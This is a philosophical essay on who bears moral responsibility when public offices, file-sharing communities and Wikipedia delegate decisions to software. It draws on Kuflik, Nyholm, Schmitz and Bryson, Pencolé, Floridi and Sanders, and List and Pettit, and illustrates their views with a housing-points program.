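In *Computers in control* (1999), Arthur Kuflik asks how much responsibility people may transfer to computers. To answer, he distinguishes six senses of "responsible", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. The examples here come from the housing office.

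| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The program's starting date made the difference between 70 points and 65 |
| Functional role responsibility | The program does the adding in the office's procedure |
| Moral accountability | The council owes the applicant a justification |
| The honorific sense | People call a conscientious officer "responsible" |
| Role responsibility | The officer has a duty to enter the facts correctly |
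| Oversight responsibility | Someone has to check that the program still works as intended, and withdraw it if it doesn't |

Kuflik combines the senses of responsibility in asking how much functional or role responsibility accountable people, acting conscientiously, could give to a computer without keeping oversight for themselves. The wording suggests that a computer can perform a function and take over at least the tasks of a role, while accountability, conscientiousness and oversight stay with people. It is doubtful that a computer can have role responsibility. A program can do a clerk's work, but if a role consists of duties, it is odd to say that the program has a role, because it cannot neglect a duty, even when it goes wrong.

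Kuflik wants people to use computers to make up for their poor memory, slowness and fatigue. He also thinks that the people who build computers, rather than the hardware, limit how reliable computers can become. People make the problem worse if they rely on programs so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind those programs. If no officer has counted waiting time by hand for ten years, there may be nobody left in the office who would find the program's date strange.

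Kuflik disagrees with Wolff, who holds that even a sensible patient gives up some of her autonomy by deferring to her doctor. Kuflik argues that autonomous people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether it belongs to a person or a computer, but cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be ready to review, at least from time to time, whether the expert is doing what they authorised, and to revoke that authority if it is not. Such review also helps with the problem of knowing whether an authority deserves to be followed. The officer can accept most totals without recalculating them if the council regularly recalculates a sample and tells him what it finds.

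Reviewing a system's record is different from overriding it in a particular case, and Kuflik uses the relationship between patient and doctor to show how to balance the two. A patient need not argue over every prescription, but she should find another doctor if the treatment keeps failing. The philosopher John Ladd is stricter where a computer's error might be disastrous, and holds that people must then keep the ability to intervene and take back control. The council can correct a wrong refusal after the applicant has spent a month in a damp flat, but a hospital may have no chance to correct a wrong dose.

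Kerr and Millar argue in *Delegation, Relinquishment, and Responsibility* that some robots should be seen as experts rather than tools, and that people should sometimes give them the authority to decide if they consistently perform better than human experts, especially when time is short. This view is compatible with periodic review, because someone has to gather evidence that the robots do better and keep gathering it as conditions change, but it counts against intervening in single cases. If doctors who overruled an expert robot usually made matters worse, a hospital would do better to let the robot's decisions stand and review its results every month.

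Kuflik's last conclusion, which resembles Lenman's worry about redundancy, is that people should do some tasks themselves even if a computer is better at them, such as choosing a present for a friend or doing the daily crossword. Overseeing the computer is no substitute for doing these tasks, since someone who only checked its choice of present would miss the point of giving one.

### Machines that act for people

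Kuflik assumes that accountability stays with people. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, argues for this on the grounds that computers are moral entities but can never be moral agents. Fabio Tollon sets out her view in an essay in Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky's collection *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Johnson calls computer systems moral entities, meaning that they are more than neutral equipment. Unlike a hammer, which has no particular task built into it, a search engine has its makers' aims built into its program. She finds three kinds of intentionality, or directedness towards an end, when someone uses a computer: the designer's, the user's and the system's. She considers the system's intentionality real but entirely a product of the other two. For example, the date the programmer chose for the housing program goes on affecting applicants long after she has moved to another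 job, even though nobody in the office intends that effect.

Johnson and her co-author Merel Noorman accept that a machine can act on someone's behalf. For example, an online platform now carries out trades that an investor once phoned a stockbroker to make. But doing the broker's task does not give the platform the broker's moral position. A traffic light and a police officer can direct the same traffic, but only the officer acts as a moral agent. Johnson attributes this difference to freedom. People choose how to act, whereas a machine's range of actions depends on what its designers and users intended. When engineers call a machine "autonomous", they mean only that it can run without human control.

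Tollon objects to both uses of "autonomous". He sees no clear line between the periods when people control a system and those when they don't, because an engineer prepares it, sets it running, finds an error, takes it back for repair and sets it running again. This is no great problem for Johnson, since people are still at work throughout the machine's operation. Tollon's more serious objection is that Johnson assumes earlier causes do not determine human choices, an assumption philosophers have long disputed. If causes also determine what the police officer does, Johnson cannot distinguish him from the traffic light by saying that designers determined what the light does. Tollon suggests less contentious accounts of autonomy, such as the ability to govern oneself or to act on one's own aims.

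Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, avoids the dispute about free will by asking what a machine can do. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket already has basic agency, because it pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. A self-driving car does this within traffic rules, which makes its agency "principled". People can also stop it, take over or change its software, so Nyholm calls its agency supervised and deferential. The car lacks responsible agency, which requires the ability to understand criticism and respond by defending or changing one's conduct. The police officer at the junction has this ability whether or not his will is free in Johnson's sense.

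Nyholm then argues that the car acts together with the person it serves. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. But if a parent tells her to rake the leaves and supervises, he thinks parent and child are acting together, even though the child does most of the raking. The car is like the child with the rake, since it drives to the shop because somebody wants groceries. To show who is responsible in such partnerships, he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult had the idea and supervises. Nearly everyone would hold the adult responsible.

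This view leaves open who is responsible when several people are involved with a machine. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. That May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on whether the person in the car supervises the driving or the company monitors and updates the car. He proposes asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. Ownership and professional roles also matter.

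In the housing office, these questions have different answers. The officer can hold back a letter and the council can switch the program off, but only the programmer understands how it counts years. Nyholm does not say how to divide responsibility in such cases. He limits his argument to machines that people can control, or at least stop and update. He accepts that a machine beyond anyone's control could leave a genuine responsibility gap.

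### AI in a public office

Nyholm calls this arrangement "collaboration". In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that this is a bad word to use in a government office because it confuses officials about their own part in a decision and weakens their agency. Their account begins with what officials do.

In their view, a bureaucracy exists to carry out the laws that elected representatives pass and to provide stewardship, which means keeping the state and public life stable over the long term. Officials agree to carry out orders they may dislike in return for secure jobs and little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. The arrangement depends on officials having something to lose. Because they care about their pay, their rank and ultimately their liberty, their superiors can hold them to the rules.

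Schmitz and Bryson conclude that a moral agent must be able to understand and discuss what others require of it, and must have a lasting aversion to penalties. Many social animals dislike punishment but cannot discuss a statute. An AI system can arguably understand a statute, but any aversion it has to penalties can disappear quickly. A developer can make a system respond to penalties and can just as easily stop it from doing so, while an operator or an attacker can alter it or erase its memory, so its response to a threat now does not predict how it will behave later.

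This argument does not require settling whether machines are conscious, which is an advantage over the claim that computers cannot be responsible because they cannot suffer. But it ties responsibility very closely to sanctions. An official who is dying and fears neither dismissal nor prison still seems to owe the applicant an honest explanation. Schmitz and Bryson assume that the purpose of holding anyone responsible is to maintain or improve society, so they can answer that the practice relies on what people are generally like. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about owing reasons will not be satisfied, though she would have her own grounds for denying that the housing program is responsible.

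If people treat a machine as responsible, the result is what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, a responsibility gap that people fail to see because they have mistaken something unsuitable for a moral agent. This mistake does harm because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who believe responsibility belongs to a single party see no need to look for human causes once they have blamed the computer.

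People can mistakenly treat a rule system as responsible when they confuse repairing it with punishing it. Floridi and Sanders, who call such software a moral agent, suggest that people could censure it by modifying, isolating or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that nobody holds a fly responsible by swatting it. If the council announced that it had dealt with the wrong refusals by deleting the program, applicants would still not know who had approved the starting date.

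People also judge machines by how human they seem. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh holds that a thing's moral status depends on how society perceives and treats it. Schmitz and Bryson find it plausible that people in practice decide this way which machines are moral patients, but they think this is dangerous because a company could then use advertising to obtain moral consideration for its product. They note that the European Union's AI Act and several earlier codes prohibit designs that deceive people into taking AI to be human-like. A user who believes that a chatbot has feelings may come to believe that it can also take the blame. This does not follow, since a newborn is a moral patient but cannot be blamed for anything. Even if the council had to treat a machine well as a moral patient, it would still owe the applicant her explanation.

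Schmitz and Bryson think it is too simple to say that AI is only a tool and that its user is always responsible. They take from Heidegger the idea that a tool serves a definite purpose and gets its meaning when a person applies it to a task. A hammer fits this description, and so does a program that adds up housing points. Many newer systems do not, because they serve very general purposes, and some can order services from other systems without a person taking each step. AI also changes the officials who use it. Some come to trust its output indiscriminately (automation bias), and officials may lose discretion to the system's designers, as Bovens and Zouridis described.

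They propose instead to think of AI as part of an organisation's structure, like its procedures, records and chain of command. They compare it to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of a body that people direct. An official may cite a system's output to justify a decision, much as he might cite a precedent, but he remains responsible for the decision. They set three conditions meant to keep him responsible.

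1. *Clear and just lines of human accountability.* Every result must have people who answer for it, and those people need real discretion as well as something to lose. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a machine he could not steer a "moral crumple zone". The housing officer would become one if the council forbade him to question the total and then disciplined him for the error.
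2. *Outputs that people can verify.* Nobody has to understand a system's inner workings for this. If a system lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents and check the list.
3. *No damage to either of a bureaucracy's purposes.* A system may carry out the law faster and still leave an office with fewer people who see things differently. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues that a bureaucracy's stability depends on such differences, which also lead some officials to question instructions or expose wrongdoing.

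The condition about verification is the hardest to meet. Schmitz and Bryson claim that people can always verify a system in a bureaucracy if they can read the laws that go in and the results that come out. But the officer could read the refusal letter and still could not tell that 65 was wrong. He would have needed the registration date and the rule for counting years. Even those might not help with a learned model that predicted who most needed a home, because there is no agreed answer to check the prediction against.

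Schmitz and Bryson are optimistic that the condition about damage can be met. They accept that the two purposes can conflict, but think public offices are usually inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other. This is a claim about existing offices, and it gives less reason for optimism the better an office already runs.

### Control and assignment

Tesla's statement after the crash raises a difficulty for all these writers. The statement described the man's position correctly if he had a fair chance to see the truck and brake, but otherwise the company was assigning him a responsibility he could not exercise. A defender of the instrument view has to say whether people remain responsible because they control the system, or only because others have decided to hold them responsible.

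Some kinds of responsibility do depend on a decision. Nissenbaum recommends strict liability for software with a large effect on society, which would make its producers pay for the harm it does even if nobody proved them at fault. She and Ladd also want investigators to assume that someone is accountable, even when it is hard to find out who. Nissenbaum would drop this assumption only if careful inquiry showed that no one was at fault. She defends accountability partly because people who expect to answer for a system take more care over it. A council can also create duties. If it appoints a manager to recalculate fifty files a month, she has a duty she didn't have the month before, and she fails in it if she doesn't recalculate them.

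Naming someone as the "responsible person" does not make her blameworthy. Cass, whose work on programs that give expert advice is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds people responsible only if they act knowingly and voluntarily. A specialist whose employer makes her follow the program's advice whatever she thinks of it is not acting voluntarily, and one who lacks relevant facts about the case is not acting knowingly. Schmitz and Bryson accept the point, saying that designing a system for oversight makes a just division of responsibility possible but does not bring it about.

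People can still be to blame for an earlier choice, as the drunk driver is. Nyholm's example is someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, so the user cannot predict or control what it will do. Kuflik's duty of oversight extends this reasoning to later years, so a council that lets its last competent checker retire without a replacement is responsible for being unable to check. In many cases, then, defenders of the instrument view can trace blame to the people who bought the system, approved it or kept it running.

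Responsibility can be traced to people only if they had a real choice and could have found out what they needed to know. A small town might have had no choice because the national government required it to use a certain program, and no way to check the program because the supplier kept the code secret. The blame would then lie mainly with the government and the supplier. In other cases, nobody may be to blame. Suppose the council tested its program thoroughly and recalculated a sample every month, but by bad luck the samples never included anyone who had moved house. The council would still owe the affected applicant an explanation and an offer of a flat.

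## The view that automated rules can carry out a community's own norms

Suppose the town's residents agree that the sick and those who have waited longest should have first claim on its flats. Nobody can be housed under this agreement until someone writes a rule, sets the points and works through several thousand files. Pencolé (2021), in *Automation*, argues that many shared norms similarly depend on such procedures. Handing part of a moral decision to a machine may take it away from people, but it may also be the only way for their norms to have any effect. This goes further than the instrument view, on which people use a program to save work. Pencolé bases his argument on Hegel's and Jürgen Habermas's writings on law.

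### Hegel on turning right into law

Hegel argues in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821) that what is right becomes fully real only when people know it and it has power over what they do. It becomes law (*Gesetz*) when it is laid down (*gesetzt*) in a definite form. Unwritten customs already guide conduct, but Hegel complains that people know them only by accident and that often only a few know them well.

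Putting a norm into definite form makes it somewhat arbitrary. Hegel says that whether an offence deserves forty lashes or thirty-nine cannot be settled by reason, although he also says that one lash too many is an injustice. The idea of just punishment sets rough limits, and within them somebody has to pick a number so that the case can end. Letting a judge choose between a minimum and a maximum doesn't avoid this, because those are round numbers too. Hegel rejects the objection that a legal code should not be written because no code can be complete. Nobody would refuse to lay down "Thou shalt not kill" for that reason, he says, or to plant a tree because it will keep putting out new branches.

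Pencolé concludes that a working legal system, partly just and partly arbitrary, is better than the pure ideal of justice, because the worst outcome is for a court to reach no judgment. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a cruel code also produces judgments. Hegel more carefully holds that a law obliges people because it is right, but accepts that a particular law may depart from what is right, for instance through somebody's self-will. He excuses arbitrariness only within the limits that the norm sets.

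On this account, the council does nothing wrong in giving illness 40 points, even though no argument could show that 39 would be worse. Someone also had to choose the date from which waiting time counts. But Hegel adds that laws bind only if everyone can know them. He thinks burying the law in learned volumes is the same injustice as hanging it too high for any citizen to read, as Dionysius the Tyrant did. The starting date was in the program's code, where the applicant could not have found it. Even if the council could defend the date as one of several permissible choices, it could not fairly hold her to it before publishing it.

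### Three burdens

Habermas explains why even well-meaning people need the help of law. In modern societies, he thinks, people can no longer take their moral norms from religion or custom, so they have to test a norm by asking whether everyone affected could agree to it in free discussion. *How is legitimacy made possible via legality?* (1987) describes two weaknesses of such a morality. The test does not guarantee a correct, clear or timely answer, and applying a very general principle to a complicated situation adds to the uncertainty. A person who does reach an answer may lack the motivation to act on it, because habit no longer supports it.

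Law helps people both apply norms and comply with them. Legislators and courts decide in advance what separates negligence from an accident, so a judge need not work it out afresh each time. Penalties give people a reason to comply even when doing so is against their interests. They also make it fairer to ask for compliance, since someone who waits her turn while everyone else pushes in goes without. Habermas agrees with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel that a demanding norm is reasonable only if those who follow it can expect others to do the same.

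Pencolé takes a third burden from Habermas's *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). A person who sees someone in danger in front of her clearly ought to help. It is much less clear whether she owes the same to a stranger on another continent, even if she knows she could make a difference by devoting herself to helping. If responsibility extended that far, almost nobody would have the means to meet it. A legal system includes agreements about where each person's responsibility ends, which makes it practically possible to live by just norms.

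In *Between Facts and Norms: An Author's Reflections* (1999), Habermas calls law a "functional complement" to a morality otherwise rooted only in individual conscience. He says conscience usually works well only when people deal with one another face to face. A resident without the laziness and cowardice that Kant blamed might still be unable to work out what she owes to forty thousand neighbours, or to do much about it alone.

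### How a norm gets into a machine

A technical system can do for norms what law does only if it is connected to them in some way. Pencolé considers three accounts of this connection and finds all of them inadequate.

The most common view, that norms lie entirely in how people use things, is less convincing for a machine with a definite job than for a screwdriver, which can tighten a screw or stab someone. The housing program takes points from people who have moved, whatever the officer intends. Wagner (2016) similarly argues in *Algorithmic regulation and the global default* that treating technologies as neutral obscures how their design affects norms and the distribution of power.

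On the opposite view, the object itself contains the norm. Langdon Winner's well-known example is a set of bridges on Long Island, built early in the twentieth century with arches too low for buses. Cars were still rare and belonged mostly to the wealthy, so the bridges kept poor Black and Puerto Rican people, who travelled mainly by bus, from the most convenient route to the shore. But the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek noted that the same arches now obstruct well-off people in large camper vans. The bridges' effect on who could reach the shore depended on the vehicles people used as well as the height of the arches.

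According to Verbeek's mediation theory, technologies help form the norms by which people judge them. Before ultrasound, a serious illness in an unborn child was a matter of fate. Once scans are available, other people may treat a missed illness as the result of the parents' decision not to have a scan. Ultrasound therefore changes what counts as being careful, even though it doesn't determine what parents choose.

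Pencolé accepts that technology changes norms, but he objects to a conclusion he finds in Verbeek, that it is absurd to assess a technology before it is widely adopted because adoption will alter the standards of assessment. By that reasoning, nobody could have criticised the housing program in advance, since the town might eventually have come to think that a move should restart the wait. But predicting that people will change their minds is a poor reason to withhold criticism, because it does not show that their current views are wrong.

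Pencolé returns to Hegel to make criticism possible again. When someone acts on a kind impulse, the impulse changes form but remains the same impulse, and the action may express it well or badly. Similarly, people who have put a norm into a machine can ask whether the machine fulfils the norm or defeats it. A case in *Democratic Algorithms* (2024) shows how a machine might defeat one. German public broadcasters have a legal duty to distribute a broad range of information about political, social and cultural events, whereas recommender systems pick similar items. A broadcaster that left its programme choices to such a system would work against its own duty, and it could know this before any viewer's tastes had changed.

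### BitTorrent

BitTorrent is a protocol, a set of technical rules that lets people copy files from one another's computers without a central store. Its designer, Bram Cohen, wanted to encourage uploading and discourage users from downloading without uploading in return. He also wanted people with slow connections to get a reasonable share, even though they could upload less.

A user searches a website for a file, and a server called a tracker directs her software to other users who can send it. Pencolé says that many of these sites are little more than businesses, but he finds well-ordered communities among the most prominent. Members of these communities have to register, and the tracker counts how much each one transfers and blocks those who download without uploading their share. Members also check new files for safety and quality, and constantly remind one another to keep a file available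 after downloading it.

The software and the ratings save members a great deal of thinking. Without them, a member who wanted to act on the community's principles would have to work out every few minutes whom to send data to, how fast to send it, and which files carried malware. The limits on downloading, and the esteem that generous members enjoy, give even selfish people a reason to share. A platform also needs only a few servers and a handful of people to circulate more works than anyone could by burning disks and sending them by post.

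Pencolé writes that everyone therefore has an interest in being a truly altruistic contributor, but a member who uploads only to keep her account is not being altruistic. The system is closer to law as Habermas describes it, which governs outward conduct but not motives. It gets files shared whether or not anyone is generous. Pencolé puts the point more attractively when he compares a rule with penalties to a promise people once made to themselves to keep to principles they accept. Experimenters have tested whether people cooperate more when they program their choices in advance.

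In law, the third burden concerned where each person's responsibility ends. Pencolé redefines it as material cost for file sharing, because he thinks the system's reach is too limited for questions of responsibility to arise. But they arise easily. If a member passes on a file that wrecks someone's computer, the victim will want to know whether to blame the uploader, the members who rated the file as safe, or the people who run the site, and the protocol does not settle this. BitTorrent therefore supports the comparison with law on knowledge and motivation, but not on responsibility. The housing office has the same gap, because a program that processes thousands of files cheaply does not settle who should be held responsible for a wrong total.

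An automated system can carry out a community's own norms and still wrong people outside the community. The members of a file-sharing site can fully endorse its rules, while the musicians and film-makers whose work they circulate without permission may have no say in them. In Habermas's theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect, including outsiders, could agree to it in rational discussion.

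### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia, the collaborative encyclopedia launched in 2001, rests on a few general principles. Articles should present different points of view neutrally, anyone may read and take part, contributors should treat one another with respect, and every rule is open to debate. Contributors also use bots, small programs that each do a specific task. Pencolé wrote in 2021 that thousands of bots were constantly at work, most of them on the English-language site, and that some had made millions of edits.

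| Burden | What contributors would otherwise face | What relieves them |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the rules require | Remembering the exact procedure for changing a disputed article or contesting a deletion | Bots that help with procedures and pick out copyright problems |
| Being motivated to follow them | Relying on everyone's selflessness | Automatic detection of obvious vandalism, leading to bans and locked articles; praise for generous contributors |
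| Organising the work | Standardising the text and code of every article by hand | Bots that tidy code, remove dead links, and label and distribute the remaining tasks |

Pencolé does not measure these burdens, so the table shows how bots could relieve contributors but not how much they do. As with BitTorrent, the last row omits who answers for a bot's mistakes. Unlike the file-sharing sites, Wikipedia lets its community discuss any bot in public and redefine what it does. It also lets individuals temporarily stop certain bots by typing a label into an article before the bot scans it.

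This goes beyond the periodic review that Kuflik recommended. A contributor who thinks a bot is about to spoil an article can act at once. If the housing office worked this way, the applicant could mark her file as disputed, and the program would have to leave it alone until an officer checked the registration dates.

Public discussion of bots is necessary partly because individual people write them. A chapter in Lovink and Tkacz's collection *Critical Point of View* describes how an editor called Tawker entered his bot as a candidate in a Wikipedia election. When other editors removed the bot's statement, he put it back and argued that any editor with over a thousand edits, human or bot, had the right to stand. Tawker then used the bot to protest in the discussion that "Bots are editors too!" He was being ironic, although the chapter later defends the same claim in a different context. An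 operator's opinions can also get into a bot's ordinary edits, where they are harder to notice, much as the programmer's guess got into the housing program. Other contributors therefore need a way to find out what the operator has told the bot to do.

### Collective autonomy

Pencolé's general condition for good delegation is collective autonomy. Law may take over the burdens of moral action as long as the community recognises itself in its law, and he applies the same test to machines. Once people no longer recognise themselves in the rules, they face an oppressive system imposed by others. Berry (2025), in *The heteronomy of algorithms*, describes this danger in Kant's terms as the heteronomy of algorithms replacing the autonomy of reason.

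Pencolé says file sharing is vulnerable in two ways. Site administrators are formally accountable to nobody, although users sometimes protest against what they do, and the culture industry has tried to shut the platforms down by legal means. Because the equipment is cheap and needs little labour, people have been able to repair or rebuild platforms after each serious blow. Wikipedia has expensive infrastructure, but it regularly asks for donations, which Pencolé thinks have kept it free of the market.

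Cheap equipment protects a site only against closure. It does not make administrators accountable, since they can rebuild a site and keep all their powers over its members. Legal action by copyright owners is also not obviously a threat to autonomy. Members may see it as outside interference, but copyright law is itself a norm that a much larger community enacted. Pencolé does not explain which community's norm should prevail when the two conflict.

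He also claims that algorithmic systems, unlike heavy machinery and bureaucracies, can typically be taken over by their users and are hard for any private owner to monopolise. This is plausible for Wikipedia, whose software and articles anyone may copy. The claim is false for the risk scores that some American judges consulted, which depended on a trade secret. Whether users can take over a system depends as much on licences, cost and the law as on its being digital.

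Recognition is in any case a weak test. If, as Verbeek suggests, machines help to form the norms by which people judge them, a community may recognise itself in a machine because the machine has changed the community. After ten years of the housing program, residents might find it natural that moving house restarts the wait. Their acceptance would count for more if they had known about the date all along and had been able to change it.

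Habermas asks for more than recognition. He says that people under law are autonomous only if, as citizens, they can understand themselves as having authored the norms they have to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he thinks a whole people could write its laws together, if at all, only in a small society where people share their ethical views and most of them take part. In a large state, citizens influence the law indirectly, through public discussion that reaches parliament and shapes what it enacts. William Scheuerman objects that Habermas does not specify where in the institutions this influence takes hold, or how. On Wikipedia, one can at least point to the public discussion of a bot and to the label that stops it.

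Habermas's earlier work suggests a further limit on delegation, whoever wrote the rules. He counts it as a benefit that markets and administrations spare people from having to settle everything by discussion. But when these systems displace mutual agreement in areas of life that cannot do without it, he calls this colonisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of privatised housing and healthcare, where landlords evict tenants in arrears and hospitals turn away patients who can't pay, with no moral qualms, because they see only an economic transaction. The same might happen in a public housing office with no interest in profit if its officers started to see a refusal as nothing more than a total below 70.

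### Where software differs from law

Pencolé's argument depends on software being enough like law, but the two differ in at least one respect that Hegel thought important. Laws sometimes clash when courts apply them to cases, and Hegel says that this gives the judge's intelligence its proper scope. Otherwise, he adds, carrying out the law would be "something mechanical from start to finish". A program that adds up points is mechanical in this sense, because it reaches its result without anyone asking what the rule means for the particular applicant.

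Habermas gives a fuller reason for wanting an interpreter. He argues that showing a norm is fair to everyone is a separate task from applying it fairly, which requires asking whether anyone has overlooked a relevant feature of the situation. The second task cannot be finished in advance, because even a speed limit that a community has agreed on carefully does not cover circumstances nobody had in mind. A speed camera, for example, records a car's speed but cannot record the sick child in the back seat.

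Hegel also offers some support for automated rules. He thought it far worse to avoid clashes by leaving much to the judge's discretion, because one person would then decide arbitrarily. Housing applicants have reason to fear an officer who interprets the rule generously for people he likes. And many files need no interpretation once the rule is clear, so a machine can add up their points without replacing a judge's judgment.

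Pencolé's argument therefore applies best to rules whose cases are usually routine, in a system that people can interrupt when a case is not. Wikipedia is unusually well suited to this because if a bot wrongly removes a sentence, other contributors can see the error and put the sentence back. A person who does not get a flat may never learn that the program miscounted her years, and even if she does, a correction cannot undo the winter she spent in a damp home. Where mistakes are harder to see or reverse, people must be able to interrupt the system before its decision takes effect.

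Wikipedia also differs from a state or a town in that its contributors are volunteers, and anyone who dislikes how the bots enforce the rules can stop editing. This protects contributors, but it also makes the apparent agreement among those who remain weaker evidence that the community accepts the enforcement, since those who objected most may have left. Pencolé notes that the most active contributors are somewhat similar socially. They are thus closer than most populations to the small, like-minded society in which Habermas thought people might literally author their own laws.

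People who need public housing cannot leave so easily. The applicant could withdraw from the list, but she would still be living in a damp flat with one bedroom too few. She has to put up with the rule whatever she thinks of it, so staying on the list is not evidence that she accepts it. In communities whose members cannot leave, the power to contest and change a rule has to take the place of the freedom to leave that people have on Wikipedia.

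## The view that groups and machines can themselves be responsible

When the housing office refuses an applicant, the letter goes out in the office's name. On the views discussed so far, saying that the office refused is shorthand for what the councillors, the programmer and the officer did. Some philosophers take the statement literally and hold that an organisation can be responsible for its own acts. Others extend moral agency to machines. If either group is right, the applicant may have a complaint against something other than a human being.

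### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of its features that an observer considers. Something is an agent at a given level if it has three properties.

- *Interactivity*: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
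- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), Floridi imagines watching various things through a video camera for thirty seconds. A rock shows none of the three properties, a postbox is interactive, a pendulum is autonomous, and a person shows all three. "Autonomy" in this sense has little to do with Kant's use of the term.

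His main example is MENACE, a device made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has 304 boxes, one for each position it may have to move from, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After the game, the operator removes the beads MENACE played if it lost, duplicates them if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. After enough games, MENACE stops losing.

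Someone who watches a single game sees no learning. Over a long series of games she can see the play change, so at that level MENACE is adaptable and counts as an agent. If she also looks at the beads and the operator's instructions, she sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level MENACE is not an agent.

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He describes two carers in a hospital, one human and one artificial, who both respond to patients, act on their own initiative and revise their methods. One kills a patient and the other cures one. Floridi argues that an observer who can't tell which carer is human should count both as moral agents. Whether an agent is good depends on a threshold. An email filter, for example, might be good as long as it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages. People set that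 percentage, so they still decide what is good enough.

The housing program does not qualify as an agent. It gives the same total for the same facts however many files it has processed, so even an officer who cannot read the code would not see it adapt. A learned model that the supplier refitted automatically every month would be an agent at the officer's level, though not for an engineer who could read everything.

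Awkwardly, this means a supplier could turn its product into a moral agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi accepts something close to this, since he thinks a level that hides the code is appropriate for software whose users may not inspect it. He warns that if seeing the mechanism always ruled out moral agency, neuroscience might one day show that no human being is a moral agent either. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a mechanism can't be an agent. But Floridi also says that people choose a level for a purpose and must justify the choice. The applicant's purpose is to find out who wronged her, which requires a level at which the code is visible.

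*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's method to reach a different conclusion. From the designer's point of view, a system that runs on a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the system could rewrite the whole table, the designer would keep strong responsibility.

### Accountability without responsibility

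Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, and they use "accountable" in a weaker sense than Nissenbaum does. For them, an agent is accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of that act, and responsible only if it also deserves praise or blame. They do not claim that anyone should blame software. A search-and-rescue dog is accountable for a rescue but not responsible for it, because to the dog the search is a game. Floridi also treats Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying not to, as accountable but not responsible.

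According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi and Sanders make this separation so that people can deal directly with a program that behaves badly when it is too hard to divide responsibility among the people behind it. Engineers can modify or delete the program. People would then be "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost".

Deleting a program, however, is not punishing it. Punishing someone means imposing a loss on her because of what she did, in a way that expresses blame she can understand. If a program has no interests, deleting it is a loss only to its owner. Himma, whose definition of moral agency requires consciousness, argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. A program with interests would still have to understand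 why it was losing something for the loss to be a punishment. If it didn't, the engineers who deleted it would have harmed a moral patient without punishing it.

Floridi concedes that re-engineering a harmful program does not punish it, any more than building higher banks punishes a river. This makes his position more believable, but it also shows how little he means by "accountable". A river is the source of a flood and people deal with it directly, yet nobody would call it accountable. Unlike a river, the program can adapt, which may help engineers decide where to intervene but gives the applicant no one to complain to.

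Deborah Johnson objects that treating programs as moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and use them. People still have to deal with the faulty program, make amends for the harm, and justify having put the program into use.

Other writers defend the bolder claim that a machine could be fully responsible. Daniel Dennett thought this possible for a computer that could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, and gave the fictional HAL 9000 as an example. John Sullins imagines a robot that does a nurse's work without anyone directly controlling it. If it also understood its duties in the health system, he would call it a full moral agent. Bernd Stahl doubts that a computer could have this understanding, because it could grasp what moral statements mean only by taking part in the way of life that gives them meaning. Dennett and Sullins set a much higher standard than Floridi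 and Sanders do. Their standard better explains why blame might have a point, because a being that understood its duties could at least recognise that it had failed in them.

### How a panel can overrule its own members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit base their case that groups can be responsible partly on a puzzle about voting. The case for group responsibility does not depend on any doubtful claim about machine minds.

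Suppose the council sets up a panel of three to hear hardship claims outside the points rule. The panel must grant a claim if the applicant's home is harming her health and the landlord cannot repair it, and must refuse all other claims. The members hold these views on one claim.

| Member | Is the home harming her health? | Is it beyond repair? | Should the panel grant the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
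| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The discursive dilemma arises when members who are each consistent produce inconsistent majority views. Here, the majority accepts both conditions and the rule that they are enough to establish the claim, but rejects the claim.

The panel has two obvious options. It can vote only on the result, in which case it refuses the claim but has no reason to give the applicant, because there is no condition that most members think she fails. Or it can vote on each condition and apply the rule to the outcomes, which is called the premise-based procedure. The panel then grants the claim and can explain its decision, although two of its three members would have refused. With three conditions, the panel can even grant a claim that every member would refuse if each member rejects a different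 condition, since each condition still passes 2–1.

List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. No method can always give a group a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of views from the members, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way by the votes on that question alone. A group that wants to act on consistent reasons must therefore sometimes adopt a judgement that most of its members reject. The group's judgements still depend on what its members think, but they cannot be worked out question by question from the members' views. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some organised groups as agents with judgements of their own.

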